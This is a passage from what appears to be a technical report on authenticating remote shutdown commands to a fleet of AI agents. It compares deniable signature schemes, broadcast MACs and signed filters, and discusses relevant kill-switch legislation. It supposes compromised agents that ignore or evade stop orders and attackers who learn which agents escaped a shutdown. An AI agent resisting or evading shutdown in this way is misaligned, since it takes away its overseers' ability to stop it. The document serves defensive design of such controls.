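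Damgård and colleagues also give a faster version, in which the signer picks a new MAC key for each pair and sends it encrypted to the agent. They use a variant of Paillier encryption, whose algebra allows efficient proofs about encrypted values. The work per agent is a fixed number of exponentiations, but setup requires generating a product of two large primes without anyone learning the primes. Neither version hides the addressees.

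### An ordinary signature inside functional encryption

In the weak scheme from the previous section, the signer encrypts an ordinary signature, which the verifier can decrypt and publish. Functional encryption avoids this problem. An agent with a key for a function f can compute f of the encrypted data but learns nothing else about it, so it could confirm that a ciphertext contains a valid signature without seeing the signature.

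In the second construction by Damgård and colleagues, a trusted party with a master secret key gives each agent j an ordinary signing key pair and a functional key for its own function f_j. This function checks that j is in D, then searches a list of ordinary signatures for one on m that is valid under the developer's public key or agent j's. If it finds one, it outputs m, the developer's public key and D. Otherwise it outputs an error.

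To send a command, the developer:

1. signs m with its ordinary signing key;
2. puts the signature in a list with t places and fills the rest with dummy values;
3. encrypts m, its public key, D and the list. The resulting ciphertext is the MDVS signature.

The agent checks that the ciphertext is well formed, applies its functional key and compares the output with the command it received. Up to t colluding agents can simulate a signature by each signing m and putting their signatures in the list. Each colluding agent accepts because it finds its own signature there, but an honest agent finds neither the developer's signature nor its own and rejects.

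The list needs more than one place because colluding agents could otherwise combine their evidence to prove that the developer signed. If the list held only one signature, agent 1 could prove to an outsider that it was either agent 1's or the developer's, and agent 2 could prove that it was either agent 2's or the developer's. The outsider could then conclude that it was the developer's.

Consistency requires every ciphertext that passes the check to contain one definite set of data, so that the signer cannot show different contents to different agents. Damgård and colleagues therefore use a form of functional encryption that guarantees this.

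An agent's public key in this scheme is its identifier, so nobody has to distribute a million public keys. The scheme also provides privacy of identities, hiding the addressees from outsiders even after the developer's signing key leaks. However, sufficiently strong functional encryption requires non-standard mathematical assumptions, and everyone has to trust whoever holds the master key.

That trust is easier to justify for a fleet of agents than for a group chat, because the developer may be generating the agents' keys anyway. But the encryption that Damgård and colleagues use does not protect against a dishonest set-up. A developer that wants consistency to protect it from its own signing software should therefore run the set-up on a separate system.

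### An encrypted bit for each agent

The 2020 off-the-record definition assumes that the outsider never obtains the developer's signing key. The MAC-based version of the construction with one DVS per agent needs this assumption, because someone with the signing key can derive all 1,000 MAC keys and check every pair. They can then distinguish a real command, in which all the MACs are correct, from a simulation, in which only some are.

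*Deniable Authentication when Signing Keys Leak* (Chakraborty, Hofheinz and colleagues, 2023) defines a stronger form of deniability that holds even if the outsider has the signing key, and gives a scheme that achieves it. The scheme's public parameters are an encryption key, pk, and a random string needed for the zero-knowledge proofs. The developer has a secret x_S and publishes F(x_S), where F is a one-way function, meaning it is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Agent i has a secret x_i and publishes F(x_i), and it also has an ordinary encryption key pair.

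To sign a command m, the developer:

1. encrypts the bit b_i = 1 to each addressee i, using that agent's own encryption key;
2. encrypts a record under pk, containing m, a global bit b = 1 and, for each addressee, the bit b_i and a value a_i, which it sets to x_S;
3. proves in zero knowledge that these ciphertexts obey three rules.

The rules apply to every addressee i:

- **Matching:** the bit encrypted to agent i is the same as b_i in the record.
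- **Unforgeability:** if b_i = 1, then a_i is the developer's secret or agent i's secret.
- **Consistency:** if a_i is not agent i's secret, then b_i equals the global bit b.

Agent i checks the proof, decrypts its own bit, and accepts if the bit is 1. With three addressees, a real signature, a simulation by agent 1 and a dishonest developer's attempt to make agent 3 alone reject look like this:

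| | Real signature | Simulation by agent 1 | Attempt to exclude agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits b_1, b_2, b_3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Values a_1, a_2, a_3 | x_S, x_S, x_S | x_1, 0, 0 | x_S, x_S, x_S |
| Global bit b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rules | All hold | All hold | Consistency fails for agent 3 |
| Who accepts | All three agents | Only agent 1 | Nobody, because no valid proof exists |

Changing the global bit to 0 in the last column would not help, because the consistency rule would then fail for agents 1 and 2. In the simulation, agent 1 is exempt from that rule because it used its own secret. An outsider with both x_S and agent 1's keys still cannot distinguish the real signature from the simulation, because the bit the outsider can decrypt is 1 in both cases and the other agents' bits and the record remain unreadable.

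The record creates a risk for a shutdown system because every genuine command contains the developer's signing secret, encrypted under pk. Anyone with the matching decryption key could recover that secret from one intercepted command and then forge commands to any agent. The scheme never uses this decryption key in normal operation, so the party that runs the set-up should destroy it. It would be better if nobody ever had it. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest ElGamal encryption, for which one can produce a public key without anyone knowing the secret key by hashing a public phrase, much like the newspaper-headline trick described earlier.

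Their final scheme gives every party two sets of keys, but the party keeps the secret keys from only one. This makes the security proof "tight", meaning that the guarantee does not weaken as the number of parties grows. Without a tight proof, the attacker's possible advantage might grow in proportion to the number of parties, which for a million agents would mean losing about 20 bits of security. Chakraborty and colleagues also outline how to build the zero-knowledge proofs with existing techniques, but warn that the result "may not be quite practical yet".

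### Gaps in the proofs

Chakraborty and colleagues also criticise the 2020 paper's security analysis because its unforgeability game does not let the attacker ask a verifier whether a signature is valid. This would make no difference for an ordinary signature, which anyone can check, but with an MDVS the answer depends on a secret key and might help an attacker construct a forgery. Agents that receive shutdown commands would routinely reveal such answers, since an attacker could send an agent many altered commands and watch whether it stops. A developer should therefore want a proof that covers this case, which Chakraborty and colleagues provide for their own scheme.

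They add that some of the 2020 proofs appear incomplete. The constructions may well be secure, but incomplete proofs remove much of the reason to prefer a formally analysed scheme over a simpler one.

Chakraborty and colleagues' own paper also needed a correction, concerning a larger scheme that combines the MDVS with encryption so that outsiders learn only the message's length and the number of receivers. They had adapted this scheme from earlier work by Maurer, Portmann and Rito, and had claimed that the earlier proofs would carry over with small changes. Maurer and colleagues then found that it was unclear how to prove the original scheme off-the-record, and repaired it. But their argument that the repaired scheme hides messages and identities does not seem to work when the attacker can obtain honest senders' secret keys, which is the case Chakraborty and colleagues care about.

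To fill this gap, the full version of the 2023 paper adds a requirement called message-bound validity. An honestly generated signature must be valid only for the message it was made for, even if someone who knows the signing key chose that message. Ordinary unforgeability does not guarantee this, because it assumes the attacker lacks the signing key. Without message-bound validity, an insider might find a harmless-looking command whose signature is also valid for "stop". Chakraborty and colleagues prove that their MDVS has this property.

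### Ring signatures, with and without encryption

*On the Black-Box impossibility of multi-designated verifiers signature schemes* (2024) presents a proof that no black-box construction from ring signatures, with a single large ring or otherwise, can produce a strongly unforgeable MDVS. A black-box construction uses the ring signature only through its normal inputs and outputs, and its security proof must convert any attack on the MDVS into an attack on the ring signature.

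The argument rests on a difference between the two unforgeability games. An MDVS attacker may obtain some addressees' secret keys, but a ring-signature forgery counts only if the attacker has no ring member's key. Suppose the ring consists of the developer and all the addressees, and the MDVS attacker asks for agent 7's key. The security proof has to supply it, but requesting it in the ring-signature game would disqualify any later forgery. If the proof could compute the key itself, it could break the ring signature without the attacker's help. The result applies only to proofs that do not treat hash functions as ideal random functions, and it leaves open whether ring signatures with additional properties would suffice.

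This argument against using one ring for everyone is convincing, but the theorem as stated seems too broad. Suppose the developer makes 1,000 ring signatures on D and m, each with a ring containing only itself and one addressee, and every agent checks all 1,000. To fool agent 8, an attacker who has stolen the other 999 agents' keys still needs a valid signature for the ring of the developer and agent 8. The attacker has neither of their keys, so a successful forgery would break the ring signature scheme itself. The agents all run the same public check, which gives consistency. All 1,000 together can simulate the signature, and the definitions in the 2024 paper don't require any smaller group to be able to, so this construction appears to satisfy them.

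Two-member rings alone would not provide deniability when only some of the agents collude, because those agents cannot make valid ring signatures for the others, and anyone can check whether a ring signature is valid. The developer can solve this by encrypting each ring signature to its addressee. Colluding agents can then fill the other places with encrypted nonsense without outsiders noticing. But each agent can now check only its own ring signature, so the scheme needs another proof to restore consistency.

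In *Foundations of Multi-Designated Verifier Signature*, Hashimoto, Yamashita and Hara (2025) construct a strongly secure MDVS from ring signatures and public-key encryption, and give a general method for using zero-knowledge arguments to add consistency. They also prove that any MDVS meeting the definition of Chakraborty and colleagues can be turned into a public-key encryption scheme that remains secure when an attacker can have other ciphertexts decrypted, so this level of security cannot be reached without public-key encryption.

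The connection is easiest to see for a one-bit message. The receiver acts as the only verifier and publishes a signing key and its verifier public key. The sender makes a real signature to send a 1, and a simulated signature, which requires no secret key, to send a 0. Only the receiver can tell the two apart, using its secret verifier key, because the definition guarantees deniability even against people who know the signing key.

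Hashimoto and colleagues also set out every security level that could be defined for MDVS schemes in which a subset of verifiers can simulate signatures, and prove that some of these levels cannot be achieved. Damgård and colleagues had already identified one such limit, on deniability, which no scheme can remove without letting compromised agents forge commands to honest ones. Hashimoto and colleagues evaluate their own schemes with conventional building blocks and with post-quantum ones, which are designed to resist quantum computers, and conclude that the schemes are practical.

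Ring signatures can also hide which of several authorised people issued a command. Kolby, Pagnin and Yakoubov (2024), in *Multi Designated Verifier Ring Signatures*, combine ring signatures with multi-designated verifier signatures, so that a member of a ring can sign for chosen verifiers. A developer with five on-call engineers could use this to let any of them stop the 1,000 agents without revealing to the agents which engineer gave the order.

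## Whether a shutdown order should be deniable

Unlike a signed list, every MDVS offers deniability. This matters only when someone who received an order, such as an agent's host, shows it to outsiders. The outsiders can check a signed list themselves, but with an MDVS they have to rely on the recipient's claim that the order is genuine.

### What a leaked order would give away

Gunn and colleagues begin their paper on deniability with the example of leaked emails. Mail servers sign outgoing mail to fight spam, but the signatures also let readers verify stolen messages after they are published. A developer that signs its shutdown orders with ordinary digital signatures would create similar evidence each time it stops an agent.

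Suppose a host publishes the order from the earlier example, command number 58 to the 1,000 agents. Readers can be certain that the developer ordered those agents to stop. If the developer numbers its commands consecutively, they also learn that it issued 57 earlier ones. An attacker who finds out what the 1,000 agents have in common might identify the malicious plug-in and then look for other companies that still use it. If the developer stopped the agents because of a dispute with a customer, the customer could publish the order to put pressure on the developer.

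Deniability does little to keep attackers away from the plug-in, because even an unproven rumour of the order is enough reason to test it. Deniability helps more in the dispute, where the customer has to persuade people who may not take its word. But the developer benefits only if it denies, or refuses to confirm, an order that it gave. Its staff would know the truth, and the developer has a lot to lose if the customers who trust it to run their agents find out.

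Kolby and colleagues suggest a use closer to a shutdown order. Someone who warns nearby hospitals of a coronavirus outbreak may want to stay unidentified to avoid questioning. An engineer who stops a large customer's agents could want the same, but signing with a company key already hides which engineer gave the order. Protecting the engineer therefore doesn't require hiding that the order came from the company.

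Deniability can also hurt the developer. A host that wants to embarrass the developer could use the keys of the agents it hosts to simulate an order that the developer never sent, such as one to delete customers' files. Honest agents elsewhere would reject the fake, but the public could not tell it from a real order. With ordinary signatures, the developer could point out that the order has no valid signature.

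### Who needs proof

A host may need to verify a shutdown order before enforcing it. Suppose one of the 1,000 agents is compromised and ignores the order. The host can end the agent's process, but a careful host will first want to know that the order is real, since it would be cutting off a paying customer. The host can check a signed list with the developer's public key, but it can't check an MDVS meant only for the agents unless it takes an agent's key.

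The developer can let hosts verify the order by adding them to the designated set. If the 1,000 agents run on 40 hosts, the order then has 1,040 addressees. Strong unforgeability protects each honest host from fake orders made by compromised agents, and consistency ensures that honest agents will accept the same order the host does. But the developer must know every host in advance and have its public key. A host that rents its machines from another company cannot prove to that company that the order is real, so the company has to trust the host. The best argument against deniable shutdown orders is probably that, in an emergency, a developer would want strangers to be able to check an order and act on it.

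The developer could address its orders to an auditor in the same way. Kolby and colleagues describe this as controlling exposure by proving authenticity only to parties chosen in advance. The auditor could then verify that the developer gave the order, but could not use the order to prove this to a court.

Customers may need proof as well. Suppose an agent stops halfway through a payroll run, and the contract entitles the customer to compensation if the developer stopped the agent but not if it crashed. An order with an ordinary signature in the customer's log would settle the question, but an MDVS would not, because a customer with access to its agent's key could have created the MDVS itself.

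Deniability would take away the evidence that is easiest to check and hardest to dispute, but an order could still be proved in court with server records and testimony. Neither kind of signature proves when the developer sent the order, because the developer can write any expiry time, so proving the time requires a log kept by someone else.

### What the law asks for

In the United States, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), or H.R. 9917, would direct the Secretary of Homeland Security to make rules for companies with large AI systems. A company would have to maintain the technical capability to do four things:

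- stop inference, meaning stop running the model;
- terminate users' access;
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the system down.

Suspending particular accounts comes closest to stopping 1,000 agents out of a million, although an account is not a running instance. The bill covers a company if it offers the system to others, the computing power used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and the company and its affiliates took in at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

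The bill has no rule on how a company should authenticate commands to its own systems, so it would allow either kind of signature, but several of its duties call for evidence. If the Secretary ordered a company to act after a serious incident, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (its operating records), notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The Secretary would verify this through "audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review". Violating these emergency provisions could cost up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. A company facing such fines would want good evidence that it had sent the stop commands, and deniability would be of little use once it had notified its users of the government order.

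Companies would also have 15 days to report any "sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down" a system. If an agent ignored a command, investigators would need to know whether the command was genuine or a fake that the agent was right to reject. They could check an ordinary signature themselves, but they would need an addressee's key to check an MDVS.

The bill instead protects confidentiality by exempting nonpublic information that companies submit to the Secretary from federal, state, local and tribal freedom-of-information laws. A developer could therefore give the Secretary its signed orders without making them available through records requests. The exemption would not stop a host or customer from publishing its own copy.

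Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. Otherwise, someone will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. In September, Senator John Kennedy planned to introduce a separate kill switch bill, but there was no timetable for a vote, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

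The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires that high-risk systems can be stopped, but this duty does not apply yet. Under Article 14, providers must let the people overseeing a system interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt. These people usually work for the organisation using the system, so the article is not mainly about remote commands from the developer. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and other articles require providers and users to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

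These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products. The stand-alone group includes AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. An agent that screens job applicants would probably fall into this group, but one that books restaurant tables would not. The law firm Cobalt notes that the Act's transparency duties, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI, have applied since 2 August 2026 as planned.

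Article 12 does not require log entries to be provable to outsiders, so a developer could probably comply while using deniable orders. The log would record that an order arrived and that the agent accepted it, but a regulator who doubted the log would have no signature to check independently.

### Claiming an order later

A claimable signature is deniable until the signer chooses to prove that the signature is theirs. Huang and colleagues wanted this for their watermarks because a company may later need to show the public that its model wrote a text, for instance to claim copyright. They found no definition of claimability for MDVS, so they adapted one from ring signatures and single-verifier signatures and showed how to make any MDVS claimable.

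Their method uses a commitment, the kind of sealed value described earlier, which hides its contents and which its maker cannot change. To send a claimable shutdown order, the developer would do the following:

1. Sign the command m for the designated set D with the MDVS, which gives σ.
2. Sign its own public key and σ with an ordinary signature scheme, which gives τ.
3. Commit to its public key, the addressees' public keys and τ, which gives c.
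4. Send m together with σ and c.

The agents check σ as before. To claim the order later, the developer reveals the contents of c and the random value it used to seal them. Anyone can then check that these match c and that τ is valid. Agents that simulate an order can use a commitment to meaningless data in place of c, and outsiders cannot tell the difference.

The definition requires that a genuine claim pass the check, that nobody can claim a signature someone else made, and that nobody can falsely attribute a signature to another signer. The second requirement holds because a false claimant would have to open c to a different public key, which the commitment prevents. The third holds because a false accuser would have to forge τ.

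A developer could instead wait until it needs proof and then sign a statement that it issued command 58, but it could also sign such a statement about an order it never sent. If a host's log from that day contains σ and c, a claim is much better evidence because it shows that the developer made the logged order. This would help, for example, when the developer says that it ordered a stop and the host ignored it.

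The method needs a small change for shutdown orders. In Huang and colleagues' outline, τ covers σ but not the message, so an outsider who sees the claim learns that the developer made σ but cannot check whether σ belongs to "stop" or to "resume". The developer should include the message m in what it signs in step 2. A claim also reveals all the addressees, because their public keys are inside the commitment. If the developer has been hiding the list from an attacker, it should wait until the investigation is over before making a claim.

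Claimability also weakens the deniability it is supposed to preserve. If the developer can prove that it gave an order, a court can compel it to provide that proof. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security subpoena documents and testimony. The developer would then control what journalists and competitors can prove, but not what the authorities can. This may be the right balance for many developers, but they would get nearly the same result by encrypting a signed order and giving it only to parties bound by a confidentiality agreement.

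Claiming also creates a problem if the signing key leaks. The claiming algorithm that Huang and colleagues define needs only the signer's secret key and public information, so the developer does not have to store anything for each order. But a thief with the key could run it on old orders to prove that they were real. The developer would lose the stronger deniability that Chakraborty and colleagues designed, which holds even when someone forces the sender to hand over its signing key. The developer could avoid this by sealing each commitment with a fresh random value, storing the values separately from the signing key, and deleting those it no longer wants to be able to use. It would then have to protect and manage another set of secrets.

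### How outsiders can tell that an order was real

Deniability works only if outsiders believe that the addressees could have faked the order. Kolby and colleagues make the simulation algorithm an explicit part of their scheme because an actual procedure is more convincing than an assurance that one exists. A developer that wanted deniable orders should publish a working simulation program that any host could run. Even then, an outsider has three ways to rule out a simulation, all of which rely on strong unforgeability. An honest agent rejects fakes made by other agents, so anyone who learns whether one honest agent accepted the order can tell whether it was real.

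An outsider can test an order by forcing another addressee to hand over its key, as the accused colleague does to the third reporter in Damgård and colleagues' whistleblower story. With agents, the outsider may not need force. Suppose host A gives a journalist an order on Monday, and on Friday the journalist gets an agent's key from host B. If the order passes the check with that key, either the developer signed it or host A already had the key on Monday. If the two hosts are competitors, the journalist can largely dismiss the second possibility.

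The risk grows with the number of addressees. If each of the other 999 keys has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one leaks is 63%. If each has a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of at least one leak is over 99.99%. Agents could reduce the risk by deleting their keys when they stop and getting new ones when they restart. But backups may still contain the old keys, and a dishonest host can keep a copy.

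Some MDVS schemes offer even weaker deniability. Damgård and colleagues point out that if only one verifier at a time can simulate a signature, and the others can recognise the fake, two verifiers can prove that a signature is real without a third key, by showing that it passes both their checks. Anyone who chooses an MDVS scheme for its deniability should therefore make sure that any group of verifiers can simulate signatures.

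A host could use the protected hardware described earlier to turn a shutdown order into evidence, as Gunn and colleagues did with chat messages. If an agent's verifier key has never left the protected area, the processor can sign a statement, called an attestation, that the checking program accepted the order. The processor's manufacturer certifies the key that signs the attestation, so people who trust the manufacturer can believe the statement even if they do not trust the machine's owner. One such agent is enough, because strong unforgeability means that the other 999 agents could not have forged an order it would accept.

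The attack takes modest work, and a student with no experience of Intel's protected hardware built the one on the Signal messaging protocol in less than three months. At the time, Intel restricted who could run such programs with full protection. Gunn and colleagues note that anyone could instead use another common security chip, which records the software that a computer has started, although this is harder.

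The developer could demand an attestation of its own before it sends any orders. For example, the whole receiving program could run in the protected area, and the developer could check that the program never makes statements about the messages it receives. This works only against an attacker who cannot change the hardware. Gunn and colleagues prove that an attacker who can change it can run the entire device, including its protected area, inside another protected system without the sender noticing. A host owns its machines, so it could do this. The only defence they find is to stop authenticating senders within the protocol and let people confirm each other's keys in person, which would defeat the purpose of an authenticated shutdown command.

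Keeping a copy of the agent's key outside the protected area, as suggested earlier, helps only if someone other than the developer holds the copy, because a simulation made with the developer's copy would still come from the developer.

Gunn and colleagues also describe a case in which everyone would want this kind of evidence. A car's airbag sensor may lack the computing power to sign all its data, but it can attach a MAC, and protected hardware elsewhere in the car can check the MAC and sign the record for accident investigators. A host could log shutdown orders in the same way, so a developer who sends deniable orders cannot know whether a host is turning them into signed records.

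In the formal off-the-record game, the attacker may not ask any verifier whether the signature is valid, but an agent that stops when it receives an order publicly reveals the answer. Suppose host A passes an order to a journalist the moment it arrives, and the journalist sees agents at host B stop a few seconds later. If host A's agents had simulated the order, host B's would have ignored it. The order must therefore be real, unless host B's agents received a different one at the same time.

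Even someone who never sees the order can often guess who sent it. A single agent may stop because it crashed, its customer switched it off, or its host lost power. If 1,000 agents on 40 hosts stop within a few seconds of each other while the other 999,000 carry on, the obvious explanation is that the developer stopped them. The developer could make the stops look like ordinary failures by spreading them randomly over a day, but some of the agents would then keep running the malicious plug-in until the day ended.

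## Remote stop commands for connected devices

Researchers in Japan have studied almost the same problem for internet-connected devices. Their usual example is Mirai, malware that infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and turned them into a botnet, a network of machines under an attacker's command. The researchers want a manager to broadcast one message to all devices that stops the infected ones and lets the others keep running. They do not try to prevent infections. In the running example, the developer corresponds to the manager and the agents to the devices.

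*Anonymous Broadcast Authentication for Securely Remote-Controlling IoT Devices* (Watanabe, Yanai and Shikata, 2021) proposed anonymous broadcast authentication (ABA) for this purpose. *Anonymous Broadcast Authentication With One-to-Many Transmission to Control IoT Devices* (Minematsu, Shikata and colleagues, 2023) simplified it and added full proofs, replay protection and timings. ABA uses MACs, so every device shares a secret key with the manager. *IoT-REX*, by some of the same researchers, uses an ordinary signature. Neither scheme is an MDVS in the sense used in the earlier sections.

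### A MAC for each device

An ABA scheme has four algorithms:

- Setup creates the manager's secret authentication key, for a fixed maximum number of devices.
- Join derives a device's verifier key from the authentication key and the device's identifier.
- Auth turns the authentication key, a command m and a chosen set S of devices into an authenticated command.
- Vrfy takes one device's verifier key and an authenticated command. It outputs m if the command is genuine and the device is in S, and an error otherwise.

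Unlike the Verify algorithm of an MDVS, Vrfy does not need the list of addressees. Its output shows whether the command is for the device running it and reveals nothing about the other devices.

Minematsu and colleagues build ABA from MACs and a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The manager derives each device's MAC key by applying this function to the device's identifier, so it has to store only one secret, however many devices there are.

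The full-fleet construction sends a MAC tag for every device that has joined. The tag covers 1 followed by m if the device should obey, and 0 followed by m if it should not. Each device finds its tag by its identifier and obeys if the tag is valid for 1 followed by m. An outsider cannot tell the two kinds of tag apart, so even the number of addressees stays hidden. This requires a MAC whose tags reveal nothing about the message. Unforgeability alone does not guarantee that, because an unforgeable MAC could still reveal the message's first bit.

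The addressees-only construction leaves out the tags for devices that should keep running. It also leaves out the identifiers, because they would reveal the addressees, so each device needs another way to find its tag. Join gives every device a second secret, y. For each command, the manager picks a fresh key for another pseudorandom function, applies the function to each addressee's y to get a label, and attaches the label to that addressee's tag. The manager broadcasts the key along with the labelled tags. Each device computes its own label, looks for it in the message and checks only the attached tag.

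The manager must also shuffle the tags. If it sorted them by identifier, an attacker who had stolen device 2's key could learn about the other addressee of a command with two tags. The other device's identifier would be lower if device 2's tag came second, and higher if it came first. Shuffling prevents this leak, but anyone can still count the tags.

A tag with its identifier or label takes 512 bits. To stop 1,000 agents out of a million, the addressees-only construction would need about 64 kilobytes and the full-fleet construction about 64 megabytes, compared with 8 kilobytes for the signed list. *Tight lower bounds and optimal constructions of anonymous broadcast encryption and authentication* (Kobayashi, Watanabe and colleagues, 2023) roughly halves the ABA sizes by dropping the labels and having each device try the tags one after another, and proves that anonymous schemes of this type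 cannot get much shorter. *Anonymous Broadcast Authentication with Logarithmic-Order Ciphertexts from DLP or LWE* (Aono and Shikata, 2023) describes much shorter commands, but only by restricting which sets of devices the manager can choose, and the spread of a malicious plug-in would not follow those restrictions.

### What ABA guarantees

In the unforgeability game, the attacker may obtain the keys of some devices and ask for authenticated commands to any sets it likes. It then has one attempt to make a device whose key it lacks accept a command that the manager never authenticated. As with an MDVS, stolen keys don't help against other devices, because each key produces tags for only one device.

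This definition excludes any command the manager has already sent to anyone, so it does not cover an attacker who redirects a genuine "stop" to other devices. The constructions still resist redirection, because the attacker would need a new tag under the new target's key.

The definition does not cover replay either. A timestamp in each command would help, but Minematsu and colleagues note that synchronising the devices' clocks generally requires digital signatures, which they want to avoid. They instead include a counter in every MAC, like the sequence number described earlier. A device updates its stored number only after it finds a correct tag, so an attacker cannot make it ignore all later commands by sending a fake one with an enormous number.

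A counter does not protect an agent against a delayed command. Suppose an attacker keeps command 58 from reaching one agent. The developer repairs that agent by other means and sends commands 59 and 60 to different agents. The repaired agent last accepted command 57, so it will obey command 58 whenever the attacker delivers it. The command's expiry time prevents this if the agent has a reliable clock.

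In the anonymity game, as in the one for MDVS, the attacker guesses which of two sets a command addresses. The attacker may have the keys of devices that belong to both sets or to neither, whereas the MDVS definition rules out an attacker who has any addressee's key. It may not have the key of a device in only one set, because it could then check whether that device accepts the command. For the full-fleet construction, the two sets may also differ in size.

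Even so, ABA would not help much against the attacker who controls 1,500 agents. With their keys, the attacker can run Vrfy for each agent and see which 500 the developer missed. No scheme can prevent this, since an agent must be able to check whether a command is for it. ABA hides only the addressees whose keys the attacker lacks. That may be enough for a factory that wants to hide its vulnerable machines from a rival, but a developer's most likely opponent is inside the agents the developer wants to stop and so has their keys.

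ABA also provides some deniability, although this is not a design goal. An agent can compute its own tag for any command and put random strings in place of the other tags. If the MAC's outputs look random, an outsider who has only that agent's key could not distinguish the result from a real command.

However, ABA lacks consistency, like any scheme with a separate MAC for each agent. An attacker who garbles one of 1,000 tags leaves one agent running while the other 999 stop. Minematsu and colleagues assume an honest manager and do not require consistency. But their devices send no replies, so the manager would not learn that one had missed the order.

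Minematsu and colleagues tested their schemes with 32-byte commands, running each algorithm five times. A laptop took about 0.015 seconds on average to produce a command for the full fleet. A Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer, took about 0.03 seconds to check a command for 1,000 devices.

Producing an addressees-only command for 1,000 devices took far longer. The MACs took 0.016 seconds, about 0.006% of the total, so the whole job must have taken more than four minutes. The shuffle took nearly all of that time because the program kept drawing random numbers it had already used and had to redraw. Shuffling 1,000 items properly takes a tiny fraction of a second, so the test program caused the delay, not the design. Minematsu and colleagues suggest preparing the shuffle in advance.

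They estimated sending times for LoRa, a low-power radio system that carries at most 250 kilobits per second. A full-fleet command for 400 devices would take 0.82 seconds to send and 0.04 seconds to compute and check. They give the same sending time for a command addressed to only 50 of the 400 devices, but their message sizes imply about 0.1 seconds. A full-fleet command for a million agents would take 34 minutes to send at that rate.

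### A signed filter instead of a list

Watanabe and colleagues wanted something shorter than both ABA and the signed list. In *IoT-REX*, the manager encodes the addressees in a filter, a compact record of a set that lets a device test whether its identifier is in the set. The test always succeeds for an addressee, but it sometimes also succeeds for another device, which is called a false positive.

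The best-known type is the Bloom filter, which starts as a row of zeros. The manager computes two hash values, h₀ and h₁, from each addressee's identifier. It then sets the k bits at positions h₀ + h₁, h₀ + 2h₁, …, h₀ + k·h₁ to 1, wrapping round at the end of the row. A device computes its own k positions in the same way and concludes that the command is for it if all those bits are 1.

Suppose the row has ten bits, numbered 0 to 9, and k is 2. The developer wants to stop agents A and B but not C or D:

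| Agent | h₀ and h₁ | Positions | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 3 | 5 and 8 | The developer sets both bits to 1 |
| B | 4 and 3 | 7 and 0 | The developer sets both bits to 1 |
| C | 6 and 1 | 7 and 8 | Both bits are already 1, so C stops by mistake |
| D | 1 and 1 | 2 and 3 | Both bits are 0, so D carries on |

To send a command, the manager builds the filter, signs the command together with the filter and k, and broadcasts everything. A device checks the signature with the manager's public key and then looks up its positions in the filter. If an attacker changes a single bit of the filter, the signature becomes invalid and every device rejects the command. The scheme is therefore consistent, like the signed list.

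The error rate of a filter is the chance that a given device outside the set passes the test. Halving the error rate costs about 1.44 bits per addressee, however long the identifiers are. *IoT-REX* includes a table of sizes for different error rates. For 1,000 addressees in a fleet of a million, they would have these consequences:

| Method | Error rate | Size in bits | Agents wrongly stopped, on average |
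|---|---|---|---|
| Signed filter | 1 in 1,024 | 14,952 | 976 |
| Signed filter | 1 in 32,768 | 22,169 | 30 |
| Signed filter | 1 in 1,048,576 | 29,387 | 1 |
| Signed list, 64-bit identifiers | None | 64,512 | 0 |
| Signed list, 20-bit identifiers | None | 20,512 | 0 |

The shortest filter would stop about 976 healthy agents by mistake, almost as many as the malicious ones it is meant to stop. Those 976 are less than 0.1% of the fleet, and Watanabe and colleagues accept that a very small percentage of devices may not behave as expected. But the number of mistakes grows with the size of the fleet, not with the number of agents the developer wants to stop, so a filter with the same error rate would still stop about 976 others if the developer wanted to stop only ten. A sensor that goes to sleep by mistake may do no harm, but an agent stopped by mistake might be halfway through a payroll run.

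The error rates for all the filter sizes in the table are also too high for the security theorem to apply. The proof requires an error rate that is negligible in the cryptographic sense, because a false positive makes a signature for one set of devices valid for another set as well. A typical choice would be 2^-128, but that takes about 185 bits per addressee, nearly three times the length of a 64-bit identifier. Once the error rate falls below roughly 2^-44, the filter is longer than the list of identifiers it replaces.

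A developer with a million agents can manage with fewer bits than the theorem requires. At an error rate of 2^-30, a filter for 1,000 addressees takes about 43,800 bits, a third less than the list of 64-bit identifiers, and the chance of wrongly stopping at least one of the million agents is about 1 in 1,000.

A developer who knows every agent in its fleet can avoid false positives by testing the filter before signing it. It looks up the other 999,000 identifiers and, if any pass, makes the filter one bit longer and tries again. Nearly all the positions change because they wrap round at a different point. The agents' software needs no modification, because it can read the new length from the filter. With an error rate of about 1 in a million, 39% of filters have no false positives, so the developer would need fewer than three attempts on average.

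Alternatively, the developer could accept the false positives and add a signed list of exceptions. At an error rate of 1 in 32,768, about 30 exceptions of 64 bits each would bring the command to roughly 24,100 bits, with no mistakes among the agents the developer knows about. Both methods depend on a complete inventory, because an agent that a customer has just started, or that the developer has lost track of, could still stop by mistake.

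Even this may not be worthwhile, since the list of 20-bit identifiers is shorter still and produces no errors. A filter is shorter than that list only if its error rate is above about 1 in 15,000, so it would wrongly stop at least 67 agents before any exceptions. The filter saves space in *IoT-REX* mainly because the identifiers there are 64 bits long, enough for far more devices than anyone has.

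### The measurements

For their experiments, Watanabe and colleagues used a vacuum filter, a newer type that takes less space than a Bloom filter. It needed about 20 bits per addressee instead of 64, with an error rate of about 0.01%. At that rate, the command in the running example would wrongly stop about 100 agents.

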